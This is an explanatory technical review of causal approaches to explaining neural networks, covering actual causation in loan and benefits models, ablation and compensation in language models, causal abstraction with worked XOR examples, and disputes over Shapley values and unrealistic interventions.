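Its running example is a loan applicant with high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network predicts a 0.66 risk of default, and the bank treats a risk of 0.5 or more as high. High expenses are an actual cause of this prediction because removing them lowers the risk to 0.41. In the causal model, removing the negative cashflow would give this applicant unsecured exposure, and her risk would stay high. But if we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow lowers the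 risk below 0.5, so it is also an actual cause. Halpern defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of variables that must be held fixed. The degree of responsibility is 1 for her expenses and ½ for her cashflow.

The algorithm tries single features first, then pairs, and so on, skipping any group that contains a cause it has already found. For each group, it does the following:

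1. It reverses the values of the features in the group and leaves open which of the others to hold fixed and which to let respond.
2. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the network's output that cover all these possibilities at once.
3. If the whole range is on the low-risk side, the group is a cause. If the whole range is on the high-risk side, none of the possibilities it covers makes the group a cause, and the algorithm discards them.
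4. If the range includes both, the algorithm picks an undecided feature, considers holding it and letting it respond as separate cases, and returns to step 2 for each. The group is not a cause if the algorithm ends up discarding every case.

The search calculates bounds through the causal model by replacing logical operations with arithmetic that gives the same results at 0 and 1, such as ab for "a and b" and a + b − ab for "a or b". The paper proves that the search ends with exactly the set of actual causes.

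Restricting features to true or false greatly simplifies the analysis because each feature then has only one alternative value. However, an analyst has to classify an income of £30,000 as "high income" or "not high income", and the cutoff can affect which causes appear. With continuous features, the analyst would have to define which changes count and what makes a cause minimal, which the paper leaves for later work.

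The running time rises steeply with the number of features. Each feature can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left free to respond, so n features give up to about 3ⁿ combinations. On randomly generated causal models, with a limit of 180 seconds per case, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features. A third of runs failed at 30 features and all of them at 34. Checking every combination took a median of 92 seconds at 20 features, compared with 5.8 seconds for the algorithm, and always ran out of time from 22 features onwards. With ten features, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the time. The method is therefore practical for a short application form but not for the pixels of a photograph.

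A complete list of actual causes can also be too much to read. Of 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one actual cause, and about 40% of all the causes found involved more than eight features. Another 18.3% of the runs had no cause, because no permitted change moved the output far enough.

The paper's case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. A network predicted which households' benefits had been wrongly assessed, so that officials could review them. The causal model had 20 features taken from federal regulations, ten of them calculated from the others. The households that the network flagged in the test data had 11 different profiles. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds and found a median of 23 actual causes per profile. When it treated the features as independent, it found a median of 50, but 14.9% of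 all the causes it found this way no longer changed the decision once the calculated features were updated.

The paper is right to call these causes spurious in a claim about households, but they are correct in a claim about the network alone, because overwriting those entries changes its output. The regulations make the causal model unusually trustworthy, although it leaves out deductions and state waivers. The network was much weaker, with an accuracy of 62.8%, when always guessing the more common answer would have scored 60.3%. That does not affect the comparison, but it means the causes explain little about the real reasons benefits were wrong.

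### Missed causes inside a network

Researchers who study a network's internals usually disable one component at a time and check whether the output changes. This method, called ablation, is a but-for test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways it misleads researchers.

Disabling components one at a time misses redundant causes. If two neurons can each raise a third almost to its maximum, disabling either has little effect, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. In cases of preemption, this method finds the active cause but misses the backup. Mueller suggests disabling the components already found and searching again, testing components in groups, and switching on inactive components. For example, when both inputs to an OR function are 0, switching on either one changes the output, which reveals both as causes.

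Effects in a network come in degrees, so a redundant component should still show a small effect. Mueller points out that researchers can still miss it, because they usually discard components whose effects fall below some threshold. But Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add together.

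The other difficulty is that dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, suppose two units in a network each copy the input x, and the output is the first unit minus the second. Changing x changes the first unit, and changing only the first unit changes the output, but changing x leaves the output at zero.

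A diagram of a network's workings would be unreadable if it kept every local dependence, so researchers have to choose what to keep. An earlier analysis of Pythia 70M, a small language model, found an internal feature that helps the model continue numbered lists. Its diagram did not show where the feature came from, because the analysis kept only parts that affected the final output. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature as the target and found a chain of earlier parts that detect numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The new analysis also found parts that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the test data more than the way the model continues lists.

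### Compensation by later layers

The best-known evidence of preemption in language models comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer than before. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units and had been proposed as the reason models learn to compensate.

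McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the layers that take over when it is disabled, and suggested that actual causation might help answer this. Under the modified definition, the original layer is an actual cause, like Suzy's throw, if disabling it changes the network's answer while we hold the later layers at their values from the intact run. Like Billy's throw, a backup that contributed nothing in the intact run is not an actual cause.

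Later work suggests that compensation is more than one phenomenon. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for hidden backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Disabling the main components for this task raised the contribution of one known backup from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen component stayed near zero. This supports Mueller's advice to search again after disabling the first causes found.

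*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from counterweights, which push against the answer in the intact model and push less when the components they oppose are removed. On the same kind of task, all seven components that fitted its predicted pattern were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both backups and counterweights in a larger Pythia model. Disabling ten components that retrieve information from the text increased the backups' contribution and reduced the counterweights' opposition almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from these retrieval components to selected later ones still weakened the counterweights' opposition, but the backups did not take over.

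A backup could have produced the answer itself, so a search for causes that misses it has missed a potential cause, whereas a counterweight only opposed the answer. When either is present, disabling a component and measuring the change in the output underestimates that component's contribution.

### Dependence on the chosen variables

The definition gives exact answers only after someone has chosen the variables. If only the inputs are variables, every network that computes OR has the same actual cause at (1, 1), the pair of inputs. When the hidden units were included, x₁ alone was a cause in the earlier network. Another network computes OR with H₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and Y = H₁ − H₂, and in this network each input is a cause by itself. If we hold H₂ at 1 and set x₁ to 0, H₁ falls from 2 to 1 and Y becomes 0. No input produces that combination of hidden values, so anyone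 who objects to such states will reject the result.

The answers need not conflict. An applicant who wants to know which entries led to her refusal needs only the inputs, while an engineer who wants to know which path the computation took through the network also needs the hidden units.

Even a fixed set of variables and equations may not settle what caused a prediction. Albantakis and colleagues discuss a king whose bodyguard puts an antidote in his tea. The king survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is another OR function. If nobody poisoned the tea, the equations and values match those of the refused applicant, so the earlier Halpern-Pearl versions make the antidote a cause of the king's survival, which few people would accept. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes from mismatches with intuition that causation involves more than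 structural equations, and adds information about what is normal. An analyst can then disregard the possibility of poisoning because it would have been abnormal. A network's weights do not determine what is normal for an applicant, so whoever asks for the cause of a refusal has to supply that too.

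## Treating an explanation as a simplified causal model of the network

Single hidden units usually make poor variables for an explanation because few of them mean anything to a person. Some researchers therefore choose a handful of meaningful variables, such as "the image contains a head", and write equations that connect them. On this view, the explanation is a causal model much smaller than the network, and it is correct only if interventions on it give the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network.

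### From units to concepts

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) argue that explanations "must be" causal models, because someone who asks why a network made a decision wants to know which changes to the input would change that decision. If a network detects a pedestrian because of a head in the image, removing the head should make the detection less likely.

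They accept that a network's units and weights already form a causal model, but consider it a poor explanation, since a user who can intervene only on neurons cannot ask about heads. Their method for image classifiers replaces the neurons with concepts:

1. At three or four layers, they train an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the layer's values into a few small images and then reconstructs the values from them.
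2. The training penalises reconstructions that change the classifier's output. It also favours compressed images that are sparse and smooth, which people should find easier to interpret.
3. They treat the compressed images as concepts, intervene on them, and fit a causal model that links inputs, concepts and outputs.
4. They rank the concepts by their expected effect on the output.

The effect of setting a concept to c is

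P(output given do(concept = c), evidence) − P(output given evidence),

and the expected effect averages this over the values of c, weighted by their probability given the evidence.

Harradon and colleagues want the concept model to match the network's distribution of inputs and outputs, and to respond in the same way when someone changes the input. These conditions don't establish what happens inside the network. For example, the XOR network and its two alternatives from earlier match one another on both conditions, and differ only when someone overwrites a hidden unit.

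Harradon and colleagues also noticed that a concept need not correspond to a single unit. An engineer could mix a layer's values with a matrix and then restore them with its inverse without changing the output, as with the earlier change of variables in the XOR network.

### Common explanation methods as causal models

Recent work applies the same view to methods that many people use without any causal model in mind. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe the goal of explanation as finding a simpler causal model that keeps the relations relevant to the user's task. A gradient attribution then amounts to a linear model,

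change in y ≈ Σᵢ [∂f(x)/∂xᵢ] · (change in xᵢ),

in which every input acts directly on the output and there are no steps in between. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, cite earlier work that fits LIME and several methods for studying a network's internals into the same framework.

If an explanation is a simplified causal model of the network, we can judge an explanation method by which causal relations it leaves out. Hesse and colleagues focus on what they call encoded absences. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's value. For example, a classifier may give "Irish setter" a higher score partly because the photograph does not show another breed's snout. An attribution for that photograph cannot highlight a snout that isn't there. Hesse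 and colleagues suggest also calculating attributions for "Irish setter" on photographs of other breeds, where the snout is present and gets a negative score.

They tested this on a small network they had built by hand, whose output rises with rightward motion and falls with leftward motion. Standard attributions did not reveal the role of leftward motion, but the new ones did. The test is fair because they knew how the network worked, but it gives little evidence of how well the method performs on large networks.

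The XOR network's output can also depend on an input being off. At (1, 0) the output is 1, and switching on x₂ would lower it to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give x₂ a score of zero, because x₂ is 0 in both inputs. But if the inputs are fair coin tosses, the marginal Shapley value of x₂ is ¼, because it averages over cases where x₂ is 1. Whether an attribution reflects the absence of an input therefore depends on which inputs the method uses for comparison.

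### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction makes the idea of a correct simplification precise. The simpler model is often called an algorithm. An alignment assigns a group of the network's units to each of the algorithm's variables, along with a function τ that converts the values of those units into a value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment covers,

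τ(state of the network on x after i) = state of the algorithm on τ(x) after τ(i).

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

A variable in the causal model may correspond to more than one unit in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a network with the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Neither unit alone is enough to tell whether x₁ equals x₂, but both are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂. The variable "x₁ equals x₂" therefore corresponds to the pair of units.

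Researchers usually test an alignment with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input and record the values of the units aligned with one of the algorithm's variables. Then they run the network on a base input, but overwrite those units with the recorded values. They make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the outputs match.

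### Testing the XOR network

The XOR network has the equations H₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and Y = H₁ − 2·H₂. One hypothesis is that it implements the algorithm "OR and not AND":

A = x₁ OR x₂

B = x₁ AND x₂

C = A AND NOT B.

Let A be 1 when H₁ is above 0, B be 1 when H₂ is above 0, and C be 1 when Y is above ½. The algorithm matches the network on all four inputs, but any other correct algorithm for exclusive or would too, so we need interchanges to test whether the network uses this one.

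Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and copy H₂. The source run gives H₂ = 0, and the base run gives H₁ = 2. The output is therefore 2 − 2·0 = 2, which counts as an answer of 1. In the algorithm, A is 1 from the base and B is 0 from the source, so C is also 1. The two agree, although neither input gives an answer of 1 on its own. Two more interchanges work as follows:

| Base | Source | Copied | H₁ | H₂ | Y | Network's answer | A | B | Algorithm's answer |
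|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | H₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | H₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | H₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four bases, four sources and two units to copy give 32 interchanges of this kind, and the network and the algorithm agree in all of them, so the accuracy is 100%. If H₂ is 1, Y is at most 2 − 2 = 0, so the answer is 0. If H₂ is 0, Y equals H₁, so the answer is 1 unless H₁ came from (0, 0).

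The match does not hold for every value someone could set. Setting H₁ to 0.3 counts as A = 1, but if H₂ is 0, then Y is only 0.3 and the answer is 0. The alignment therefore has to exclude values like 0.3, which H₁ never takes on these four inputs.

The earlier rivals get mixed results on the same test. The rival in which H₁ causes H₂ agrees with the algorithm in 27 of the 32 interchanges, or 84%. For example, copying H₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) also raises H₂ to 1, so the rival outputs 0 where the algorithm outputs 1.

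The rival in which H₂ causes H₁ agrees in all 32, even though the algorithm has no arrow from B to A. Interchange intervention accuracy usually misses this difference because it compares only the final answers. If we copy H₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 0), H₁ rises to 1 in this rival, so A should be 1, but the algorithm has A = 0. Both give a final answer of 0. The definition of abstraction requires every variable to match, so this rival fails it despite an accuracy of 100%. A researcher could catch the error by checking A and B as well as the output.

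We can also rule out a different algorithm for the real network, one that computes exclusive or as C = P OR Q, where P = x₁ AND NOT x₂ and Q = x₂ AND NOT x₁. In this algorithm, copying the value of P from (1, 0) into (0, 0) gives 1, and copying it from (0, 1) gives 0. But the network's hidden units have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both interchanges must give the same output in the network, however we align P and Q with the hidden units.

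### Variables spread over many units

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in units of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can hide a match, using a network for AND with the equations

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8.

The network's answer is "true" when O is above 0, which happens only at (1, 1). Suppose the algorithm copies x₁ into V₁ and x₂ into V₂, then computes V₁ AND V₂. We match V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. If we run the algorithm on (0, 1) but set V₁ to its value from (1, 1), the algorithm's answer is "true". Doing the same with H₁ in the network gives O = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's answer is "false".

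The match appears if we describe the same layer with different coordinates:

Z₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂

Z₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂.

This is a rotation by 20°, and apart from rounding it gives Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = x₂. Copying Z₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) makes both coordinates 1. Rotating back gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, so O is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm requires.

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates to give each variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation R, the program repeats these steps:

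1. It picks a base and a source input and works out the algorithm's answer after an interchange.
2. It runs the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and applies R to the values there.
3. It copies the coordinates for the chosen variable from the source to the base, reverses the rotation, and finishes the base run.
4. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts R slightly to reduce the difference.

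The network's weights and the algorithm stay the same throughout.

The main test used a network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, distributed alignment search reached an accuracy of 100%. A direct search over groups of neighbouring units reached 60%, and the alignment with individual units that was closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. An algorithm that only stored the first object did little better than the 50% expected by chance. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the examples used to fit the rotation and from the best of three attempts.

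A second test suggests that a variable can score perfectly even when the network stores only the information needed to compute it. BERT, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The search found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation split the same coordinates almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. At that point, the model had apparently stored the words but not yet computed the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same check failed to recover the first object from the equality variable, so that network seems to have stored the relation itself.

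### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the map to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if a researcher may use any reversible map within each layer, then every algorithm for a task matches the network perfectly on interchange interventions. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
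- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the units leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The XOR network does not meet the second assumption, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations in its hidden layer, and it has no spare unit. That is why we could rule out the algorithm with P and Q. Larger networks are more likely to qualify. The paper also proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption before training if they calculate with unlimited precision.

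A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose another network solves exclusive or with three hidden units that have different values for all four inputs. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and map the hidden values for input k to (k, k, k), so that each coordinate identifies the whole input. We assign the first coordinate to P and the second to Q, and leave the third unused. We can then look up the value of P from the input's number.

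Suppose we copy P from input 3, (1, 0), into input 1, (0, 0). The coordinates become (3, 1, 1). No input produces this combination, so we can still decide which hidden values it stands for. P is 1 and Q is 0, so the algorithm's answer should be 1. We choose hidden values from which the network also outputs 1, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. We complete the map by doing the same for every remaining combination, with different hidden values each time.

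Every interchange now succeeds, but only because we worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and built them into the map. We could have done the same for "OR and not AND" or any other algorithm that fits. This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while one who allows any map is using a test that every algorithm of suitable size passes.

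### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist but does not show that a program could find them. The researchers therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, as in the earlier study. The non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer for the algorithm that checks both pairs, so a claim about which layer holds the result depends on the type of map. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

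The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. The non-linear maps were 100% accurate for untrained models of every size. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the researchers could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the smaller trained models.

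The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. The map can affect the answer only during an interchange, because in an ordinary run the program applies the map and then reverses it. If a model fails the task in ordinary runs but agrees with the algorithm in every interchange, the map must be supplying some of the computation. Comparing accuracy in ordinary runs with accuracy in interchanges can therefore expose a misleading match if the network has not learned the task, but not if it has.

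The non-linear maps failed for the algorithm that stores the first of the four objects. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, but in these experiments that is true only of this algorithm.

### Three replies

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. A unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, so later layers can easily use information that earlier ones store linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of small networks that store variables non-linearly, but of no confirmed case in a large pretrained language model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites one, a model that arranges the days of the week around a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite what appears to be the same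 research as evidence of linear features with several dimensions. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, but no single direction in that plane gives the day.

Restricting the map makes a false match harder to obtain, but not impossible. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied rotations to random networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

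Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. A map that stores answers should fail on cases it has not stored. In the experiment with names, accuracy on new sentences was high when the names had appeared in training but low when they had not, so an ordinary test set was not strict enough. Passing a stricter test would still not prove that the network performs the whole computation, since a complex map might learn a general rule of its own.

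Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider generalisation part of what makes an explanation good. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and we explain this by saying that she checks whether the two items in each pair are the same, then compares the results. We should then expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided that she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, she was at best judging whether two faces were the same, rather than sameness in general.

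The remaining reply is to accept that the choice of map is an assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They discuss a circuit for the task with two pairs in which one unit, D₁, records whether the first pair match and another, D₂, already holds the final answer. No unit records whether the second pair match, but this can be recovered by comparing D₁ with D₂. To change the result for the first pair alone, an experimenter has to overwrite D₁ and give D₂ a new formula. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair, because someone who knows the algorithm could use it to control the circuit, but they doubt that it would be a good explanation of how the circuit works.

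*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* similarly recommends linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers who train classifiers to read variables from hidden layers have faced the same trade-off for years without agreeing on how to make it.

This concession seems right, and the approach can still make testable claims. The claim that the XOR network implements "OR and not AND" under three stated thresholds could have been false, and anyone can check it. The theorem undermines only the much weaker claim that some map produces a match. A match is therefore much stronger evidence when a researcher chooses the permitted maps before the test than when they keep making the maps more complex until the accuracy reaches 100%.

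### Comparison with input attributions

Attributions that use only outputs cannot distinguish the real XOR network from other networks with the same outputs, whereas causal abstraction can identify which hidden unit corresponds to OR and which to AND. Attributions for the network that compares pairs could show how much each object affected an answer, but not whether the network compares the objects within each pair before it answers.

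Unlike many attributions, a test of causal abstraction requires access to the network's internals, a class of permitted maps, and a candidate algorithm to test. If nobody has proposed a suitable algorithm for the bank's network, an attribution may be the only explanation available.

An algorithm also lets people answer more questions than a single set of scores does. Suppose researchers found that the bank's network refuses applicants who have a low income or few savings, unless they have a guarantor. An applicant could use this rule to work out the combined effect of several changes. But if the rule agreed with the network in only 95% of interchanges, it would be less reliable for her than for the researchers, because she could not tell whether her case was among the exceptions. The bank would have to run the network on her new details to find out.

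## Disputed interventions: unrealistic inputs and unreachable internal states

Researchers often test a network on inputs or internal states that would never occur in use. Calculating a marginal Shapley value may combine one applicant's income with another's savings, and an interchange intervention combines hidden values from two inputs. Some researchers accept the resulting effects as facts about the network. Others think an explanation should cover only what the network does with inputs and internal states that occur in use.

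### Two networks that agree on all the data

The networks f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ illustrate the disagreement. As before, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. Suppose x₁ records whether a bank's applicant has a steady job and x₂ whether an employer pays a salary into her account. Both networks output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so swapping them would not have changed the output for any past applicant. As shown earlier, their conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) are identical, but their marginal Shapley values give all the credit to x₁ for f and to x₂ for g.

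Those who consider only inputs that occur in the data conclude that f and g are the same decision rule written in two ways, and that the difference in their marginal scores has no consequences. Others set the inputs directly and conclude that f uses the job field while g uses the account field, a difference that can't be seen in the conditional scores. This difference starts to matter when someone applies who has a job but no account because her employer pays her in cash. Her input is (1, 0), and the two networks give her opposite answers.

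Other networks fit this population equally well. Let a be a network's output at (1, 0) and b its output at (0, 1). If it outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), its marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are

φ₁ = (1 + a − b)/4

φ₂ = (1 − a + b)/4.

The training data contain no information about a or b, but the scores depend on nothing else:

| Network | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal score of x₁ | Marginal score of x₂ |
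|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 4x₁ − 3x₂ | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1½ |
| 2x₁x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

All four have conditional scores of ¼ and ¼.

### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional scores in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is zero everywhere on it, so adding any multiple of x₁ − x₂ to a network's formula changes no prediction on real data. Adding 3(x₁ − x₂) to f, for instance, gives 4x₁ − 3x₂. Frye and colleagues think an explanation should stay the same when the formula changes but the predictions on real data do not.

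Critics of unrealistic inputs mainly object that the network was not trained on them, so its outputs there may be arbitrary. For example, if we keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and fill in the rest from another digit, the result is usually not a digit, and the network has no correct answer to give.

They also tested marginal and conditional scores on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy copy of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A tree-based program detected the outliers perfectly, and they counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five features the five highest scores. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The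 conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

Frye and colleagues blame the program's uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs. But a record that combines features from a "0" record and a "1" record is an outlier, and the program often labelled it as one. The marginal scores may therefore have correctly measured the effects of setting the inputs. The experiment shows that those effects are a poor guide to what made a record unusual.

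In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex was zero in the second version, while the conditional scores were similar in both. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias. The zero seems right about the sex field itself, because the penalty made the network rely on other features instead. As before, though, it does not show that the network treats men and women alike.

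They also show what conditional scores measure when a model is very accurate. If the model's output equals the true probability of the outcome, then v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S. To check this, they trained 1,024 models to predict LSD use, one for each subset of ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten. Conditional scores are therefore useful for learning which features are informative, but they reveal little about how a particular model works, because any other accurate model would have nearly the same scores.

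### The case for leaving the data

A network has an output for every input, including inputs nobody has submitted yet. If a bank uses 4x₁ − 3x₂, the first applicant who has a steady job but is paid in cash will get an output of 4, and the first who has a salary payment but no steady job will get −3. The marginal scores of 2 and −1½ are a warning that something is wrong, whereas the conditional scores look normal. That networks are unreliable on unusual inputs is therefore also a reason to examine those inputs, at least for anyone responsible for the network's robustness.

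Staying on the data has other drawbacks. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that conditional scores violate some natural requirements for attributions, and shows that someone can manipulate them by changing the model off the data, even when they are calculated exactly. Part of the difficulty is that real data seldom have a clear boundary. If one applicant in a million is (1, 0), changing the network's output for that input hardly affects its accuracy but can completely change the explanation that applicant receives.

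Conditional scores are also hard to calculate because, with many features or continuous ones, few past applicants match the kept values exactly. Frye and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate either the missing features or v(S) itself, and that model's errors carry over into the explanation.

Some marginal scores use only realistic inputs. In the earlier population of borrowers, all four combinations of savings and steady job occurred. The marginal and conditional scores differed because they weighted these combinations differently, so an objection to unrealistic inputs gives no reason to prefer one score over the other.

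### Explanations that someone has made misleading

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can mislead users of LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered inputs that often look unlike real ones, so the owner can build a model that behaves one way for real people and another way for the altered inputs. The explanation then mostly describes how the model behaves on the altered inputs.

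Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, extended this to partial dependence plots. They altered a model of car insurance claims so that the plot for the driver's age became almost flat, while keeping nearly all the original predictions for real drivers. Age and years of holding a licence had a correlation of 0.92 in the data, so a plot that changes only age includes impossible drivers, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 30 years. The altered model's outputs for these drivers cancelled the real pattern in the plot.

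The method also worked on a neural network trained on 5,836 criminal-justice records, where no other feature had an absolute correlation with age above 0.58. In a simulation with six features, it worked with correlations of only 0.3 between each pair, although the manipulated model then kept its original predictions for about 92% of real cases rather than nearly all. The plot for one influential feature became roughly flat, and the plot for a feature with no influence sloped upwards. An auditor therefore cannot rule out manipulation by checking that no two features are strongly correlated.

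A flat partial dependence plot, like a score of zero, can result from effects that cancel. In the network 2x₁x₂ − x₁, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 0, so the partial dependence on x₁ is flat if x₂ takes each value equally often.

Xin and colleagues recommend drawing a separate curve for each person alongside the average. For 2x₁x₂ − x₁, this would show one group of lines going up and another going down. In their tests, the individual curves exposed the manipulation only when the plot showed all of them. Curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of it. Xin and colleagues also advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair, especially when the people who produce the plot have an interest in the result.

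Conditional plots avoid inputs that describe impossible people, but Xin and colleagues point out that these plots, like conditional scores, can attribute an effect to a feature that has none.

### States that no input produces

The same dispute arises inside a network. In the XOR network from earlier, setting H₂ to 0 at (1, 1) leaves H₁ at 2 and gives Y = 2. No input produces this pair of hidden values, even if we allow inputs other than 0 and 1. Y also never exceeds 1 in an ordinary run.

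Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that copying values between runs must sometimes create internal states that no input produces, unless every combination of the units' individual values occurs on some input. The XOR network fails this condition. On its four inputs, H₁ takes three values and H₂ takes two, but only three of the six combinations occur.

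Grant and colleagues also examined three methods commonly used on large language models: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing a layer's values with a simplified reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced hidden states that differed measurably from natural ones. They note that this difference alone does not invalidate the findings of such experiments.

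Some of these differences are harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the hidden state h doesn't affect later layers. If the later layers respond only to the sign of a positive value, copying in a different positive number may create a combination of values that never normally occurs but leave the answer unchanged.

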